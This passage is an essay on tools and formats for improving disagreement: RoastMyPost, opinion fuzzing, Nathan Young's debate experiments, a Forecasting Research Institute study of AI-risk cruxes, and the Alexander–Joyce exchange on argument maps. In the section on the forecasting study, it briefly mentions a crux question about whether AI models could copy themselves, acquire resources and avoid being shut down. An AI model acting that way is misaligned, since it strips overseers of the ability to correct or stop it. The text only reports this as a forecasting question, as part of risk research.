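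Gooen released RoastMyPost on 17 December 2025. Language models and ordinary code check a submitted blog post for false statements, fallacies, arithmetic errors and broken links, usually within five minutes. Another check looks for predictions in the text and compares the writer's probabilities with a model's. In *Announcing RoastMyPost*, Gooen warned that the rate of false alarms was significant. He recommended using the tool to flag possible problems to a person, not to pass public judgment on a text.

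Early users agreed with the warning. Aidan Kankyoku found that most of the flags he opened were misunderstandings. The tool flagged a sentence in his introduction as unsupported, though most of the post argued for it, and flagged a view he had described only to criticize. It also marked his figures on farmed shrimp and chickens as questionable. Gooen thought it had confused the number of animals killed with the number alive at one time, and admitted that the fallacy check was too aggressive. Under the LessWrong copy of *Announcing RoastMyPost*, a user reported that the tool had found two real errors but had also flagged the introduction for wild leaps of logic. The user suspected that it had never read the second half, which contained the justifications. This seems likely, because RoastMyPost splits posts into chunks and checks each separately.

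A similar tool could do some of the fact-checking TsviBT wanted during debates. At the error rate these users saw, it would have interrupted the speakers too often with bad objections. But most of the complaints date from December 2025, when nearly all the checks ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

Language models often give different answers to the same question. Gooen's *Opinion Fuzzing*, published two days after he released RoastMyPost, suggests dealing with this by asking a question many times while varying the model, its persona and the wording, then studying how the answers vary. In his hypothetical example, the question is whether US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. Combining twenty wordings, five models and four personas would take 400 queries, which he estimated would cost between about $0.11 and $3.80, depending on the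 model. The median answer might be 62%, with a range from 35% to 85%, and asking whether the target is "achievable" might raise estimates by about 12 percentage points.

If a change of wording really moved the answer that much, two people who disagreed by 12 points might have understood the question differently, and they could check that before looking for a crux. But the spread of answers doesn't measure how much people disagree. Gooen noted that models share much of their training data and so tend to make the same errors, and that simulated personas may not capture how real experts differ. He had a small test application that plotted how much various models agreed with a statement and how confident they were. In one trial, many models changed their answers when given an article on the subject, but critical comments under the article seemed to have little effect.

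All of these tools make claims easier to compare or check, but none moderates a dialogue. Foretold could have shown that Gooen and Vaniver gave different odds on the success of forecasting software. But Gooen learned that he had misunderstood Vaniver when he was stopped and asked what Vaniver had just said, which Foretold would not have done.

### The end of QURI's development work

On 19 June 2026, Gooen announced that QURI was going into maintenance mode after about seven years. It would keep Guesstimate, Squiggle's website and RoastMyPost running but develop no new software and do no new research. It would formally wind down Foretold, which had not worked for some time. Gooen was leaving for a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind and thought he was unlikely to return full-time.

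Gooen said that tight computing budgets had recently held him back, and that he had become more concerned that very powerful AI might arrive soon. When the offer came, he decided after a lot of deliberation that it had a higher expected value than continuing QURI. QURI had also struggled to raise money. It had mostly asked for much less than $1 million a year, and two large funders interested in this kind of work had closed their programs fairly quickly. Gooen had considered running the software as a business, but he thought the market was small, and he cared more about helping researchers than selling to companies.

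This met the first of the two cruxes he had accepted in 2019, that he would stop if he found something with a higher expected value to work on. It's less clear who was right about the software. Foretold's fate is roughly what Vaniver would have predicted, and the loss of the funders suggests that even effective altruists were less eager customers than Gooen had come to hope. But he reported that researchers still used Guesstimate and Squiggle, and his second crux called for a test by strong programming teams, which a team with only a few full-time staff hardly provided.

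## What later trials and critics say about redesigning debate

Thirteen months after Arnold asked for trial runs, Nathan Young, who organizes conferences and hosts a podcast, described several of his experiments in *Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest* (2025). They were aimed at the first problem Arnold had listed, the awkwardness of having an audience, though none was a double crux. Young suggests that debaters have to think about how they look, which stops them from admitting mistakes. He first tried protecting the debaters' status, then giving the most prestigious role to someone else.

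### Young's experiments

At The Curve, an AI conference, Young moderated two debates more firmly than most moderators and gave each speaker blocks of time to control the discussion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AI to transform the world within a decade, debated Sayash Kapoor, who expects it to change the world gradually, as electricity did. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, debated Gabriel Weil, a law professor. Young thought the debates were "okay but not great." Both took a long time to reach the main disagreement. Ball and Weil had arrived without really understanding each other's positions, and they weren't interested in being moderated.

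Young has since considered asking debaters to talk beforehand, which might save the audience twenty minutes. But finding out where you disagree is much of the double crux skill that Arnold wanted people to see.

At LessOnline, Young tried a role-playing format he had thought up with Ray Rafiq. In debates of about ten minutes, a king or queen set the topic, two knights argued about it, and a fool asked questions. Young thought the knights were much less focused on their own positions than debaters in other rapid-fire formats would have been. They presumably had less to lose by giving up a point, because they were partly playing a game and the person with the highest rank was not arguing. The format would need changes before it could be used for a double crux, because ten minutes is half the time CFAR gave its workshop pairs and a knight who is only playing a part has no belief to change.

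Young was happiest with a panel on the future of the Democratic Party. Oliver Habryka, who heads the organization behind LessOnline, was the only questioner, and Young's job was to guard Habryka's time and attention. When a panelist called on someone in the audience, Young asked Habryka whether the question interested him. Habryka said no, so the panel didn't answer it. Later, when Habryka wanted to think, Young made the room sit in silence until he was ready.

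This partly addresses hamnox's 2017 complaint that neither participant in a double crux represents the audience. Habryka could ask about whatever he found unclear or important, but this only helps viewers who have the same questions. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten who has moderated debates for several groups goes further and sees the moderator as the audience's advocate. The commenter compares the job to giving an eye test, because the moderator keeps adjusting an example and asking whether it makes things better or worse.

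Young concluded that the choice of questioner matters a lot, and said he might in future find a good one before choosing the panelists. This is plausible, but it rests on his own impression. He reports no audience survey, and the sessions differed in topic, length and speakers. Habryka's skill could explain the best session as well as the format could. Young doesn't say which session took place at Manifest, a forecasting festival. In *Do you want to do a debate on youtube*, Young (2024) had mentioned testing a new format there, which many people seemed to enjoy.

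Readers of Young's post on LessWrong proposed goals that an organizer could measure. One wanted the moderator to be able to restate both positions and the main reasons for them. Another suggested "Crux Speedruns," in which two opponents work together to find their crux as quickly as possible and their time goes on a leaderboard. This would make the exercise cooperative, but it would reward pairs for settling on the first crux that sounds acceptable. Arnold and gjm took only a few exchanges to reach "the balance of benefits and harms," which would have given them a good time without resolving any of their disagreement.

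Young also described a device built by Duncan Haldane that let audience members turn a knob to light a lamp on their head green when they were interested and red when they were bored. Young didn't see it in use. It would demand less of viewers than Arnold's shared document, and a facilitator could see at once that half the room had lost interest, but not why.

### A measured search for cruxes

The best measurements come from a project that finished before Arnold wrote his post. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

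Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The eleven concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one call with someone from the other group. The pair summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. These calls were close to a facilitated double crux without an audience.

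Here "crux" had a looser meaning than in CFAR's classes. It meant a question whose answer, usually available by 2030, would shift someone's probability of catastrophe. Participants and staff suggested about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and some of those into questions for forecasts that took about an hour.

The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but not necessarily because of the skeptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the policy response to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to react.

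The strongest crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair who had the median result, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
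|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A positive answer would widen the gap between the two. The question narrows it on average only because both think a negative answer is more likely, and a negative answer would reassure Yael. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two people's forecasts into a 22% chance of a positive answer and calculate an expected gap of 21.48 points, about 5% smaller than before. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7 points. Their figure probably differs because they used a logarithmic score, but either way the question removes about one point of disagreement out of 23.

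By CFAR's definition this wasn't a double crux, because neither answer would bring Blake or Yael close to the other's view. Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of a good one. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether that will happen, so by 2030 they would almost completely agree. Eight weeks of searching produced no question like this for the typical pair.

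This is partly because your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely you think each answer is. A skeptic at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to news that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Very confident people will seldom expect a near-term question to change their minds much, however well a facilitator runs the conversation.

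Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each group could summarize the other's best arguments in roughly that group's own terms. The groups were also closer on some questions than in their headline forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The skeptics saw a 30% chance of a severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as the death of half the population, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected it in 2450.

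Each group's most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether superforecasters would become much more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates, though learning the answer would, on average, make the two groups disagree more. If people rely this heavily on their peers, a double crux between two strangers has limited power to change their minds, and a public one might work better if it included someone each side already trusts.

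Later evidence makes it seem even less likely that near-term facts will settle this dispute. The skeptics had come from a 2022 forecasting tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of its questions to resolve. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But across the tournament, people who were accurate about short-term questions didn't tend toward any particular view of the long-term risks.

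Kapoor and one of Kokotajlo's co-authors had a similar experience in July 2025, at a two-day workshop where participants tried to find near-term disagreements that they held strongly and, to their surprise, failed. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, acting as a go-between, then drafted a statement of what the two camps agreed on, which they revised and published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It lists eleven points, including that strong AI developed in the next decade would not be a normal technology and that nobody has solved how to align AI with human values. This is very close to the remedy Arnold recommended in 2017. It gave readers a clear account of the dispute but didn't let them watch anyone reason.

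AI risk may be an unusually hard case. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had done joint research with their opponents. About 34% of responses described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own intuition held and when their opponent's did. Vaniver's change of mind about forecasting software in 2019 was of this kind.

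### Scott Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander, who gives grants through his blog Astral Codex Ten, often receives applications for projects to fix debate and turns them all down. In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (May 2026), he gives four reasons to expect these projects to fail.

He begins with argument maps. The claim that lockdowns hurt the economy, for example, doesn't show that lockdowns are bad, even if it is true, until you know how large the harm is, what the benefits are and how to compare them. A person who objects to lockdowns on civil rights grounds may not care about any of this. Adding more circles to the diagram makes it more accurate but harder to use. Vaniver had voiced a similar worry in 2019.

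Arnold's design doesn't depend on a map, which a commenter added. Two people looking for a double crux can also ignore most of the lockdown diagram, because they only need the claims that would change their own minds. But if your view depends on the sum of all the costs and benefits, Lewis's objection from 2017 applies again, and the crux is nearly as complicated as the original question.

Alexander's second objection is more serious for Arnold. He thinks disputes rarely depend on a false fact, and that people who have to give one up usually keep arguing on other grounds. His example comes from a panel on why people disagree about AI risk. The panel's closest thing to an answer was that some people give a lot of weight to a theoretical argument that AI progress will explode, while others distrust such arguments and assume that things rarely change very fast. Rosenberg and colleagues had found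 the same split between their two groups, after far more work.

A strict judge would call a double crux that ended at the question of how much to trust theory a failure, because no observation by 2030 is likely to settle it. It could still succeed for an audience, because someone who had thought one side ignorant would learn that both understood the arguments and weighed them differently. The pair could also keep going. Under the institute's summary of its results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader suggested that the concerned group relies on theory because it is predicting a break with history and so has less precedent to cite. Another replied that long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Two participants could test that claim by agreeing on a list of old predictions that rested on such arguments and checking how many came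 true.

The third objection is that nobody will use the product. Like a dating app, a debate app needs enough people that everyone can find a partner, and Alexander thinks most people online would rather embarrass their opponents than argue with them carefully. This objection hardly applies to a festival session, which needs only two invited speakers and already has an audience. But speakers who accept the invitation may still not accept the format, as Young found with Ball and Weil.

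Finally, Alexander asks what tool for arguing has caught on in the two thousand years since Socrates. The nearest thing he can think of is r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their views, but he points out that it is a community and doesn't change the mechanics of argument.

### Joyce's reply and the Diablo Canyon map

Jamie Joyce runs the Society Library, a nonprofit that builds argument maps. In her response, *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, she accepts that an app won't resolve fights on Twitter. She also agrees that disagreements are often about how to frame a question or weigh evidence, and that no map will change the mind of someone who doesn't want to change it. But she says her maps are for readers, such as a city council member who has to vote tomorrow and hasn't read the research. She compares them to a trial record,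 which helps the judge and later students more than the two lawyers.

Joyce's main example is the dispute over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. The Society Library's staff extracted 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references. The work took about 8,000 hours, and the map was unfinished when the grant ran out. Joyce says that AI now lets her team build maps ten times as large. She thinks a map should record the endless follow-up questions in Alexander's lockdown example, and her software has more than twenty kinds of link between claims, including "qualifies" and "makes less probable."

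Joyce has an obvious stake in the maps. She makes them, the figures are her own, and she asks for grant money in the same essay, which she had Claude rewrite in Alexander's style as a joke. She names several organizations that have asked for her help, including the Internet Archive and OpenAI's policy team. That shows some demand, but she doesn't say whether a map helped anyone make a better decision.

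Her distinction between disputants and readers is still useful for a public double crux, because the two groups need different things. Nadia and Tom can ignore every reason that isn't a crux for them, but the third housemate, who worries about mice, could find her own objection on a map even if they never mentioned it. A map prepared before the event would let viewers do this without distracting the disputants, but it would have to be far smaller than the Diablo Canyon map, which took 8,000 hours. Another commenter on Alexander's essay argued for simple shared notes, which let people leave a point without losing it and make it safer to concede one, because everyone can see how much of the disagreement remains.

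Readers can also get a map of a disagreement without bringing the disputants together. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the arguments that optimists and pessimists about AI made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and claims that this gives bystanders much of what the forecasters took months to work out. The method takes little effort, but it covers only the reasons people give in public. It would miss answers like Yael's estimates after each possible answer from METR, which she gave because somebody asked for them.

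Joyce rejects the claim that nothing has worked in two thousand years. She counts Plato's dialogues, legal briefs and Aquinas's lists of objections and replies as argument maps in prose. This stretches the term, but she is right that people have long argued in structured ways. Most of her examples come from professions or schools that train people in them for years. The moderator who compared the job to an eye test had also worked for Braver Angels, a group that organizes debates across political divides. The moderator thought that the group expanded too widely, and that ten debates on one campus would teach people more than one on each of ten campuses. Arnold, by contrast, had hoped for one or two sessions at a festival.
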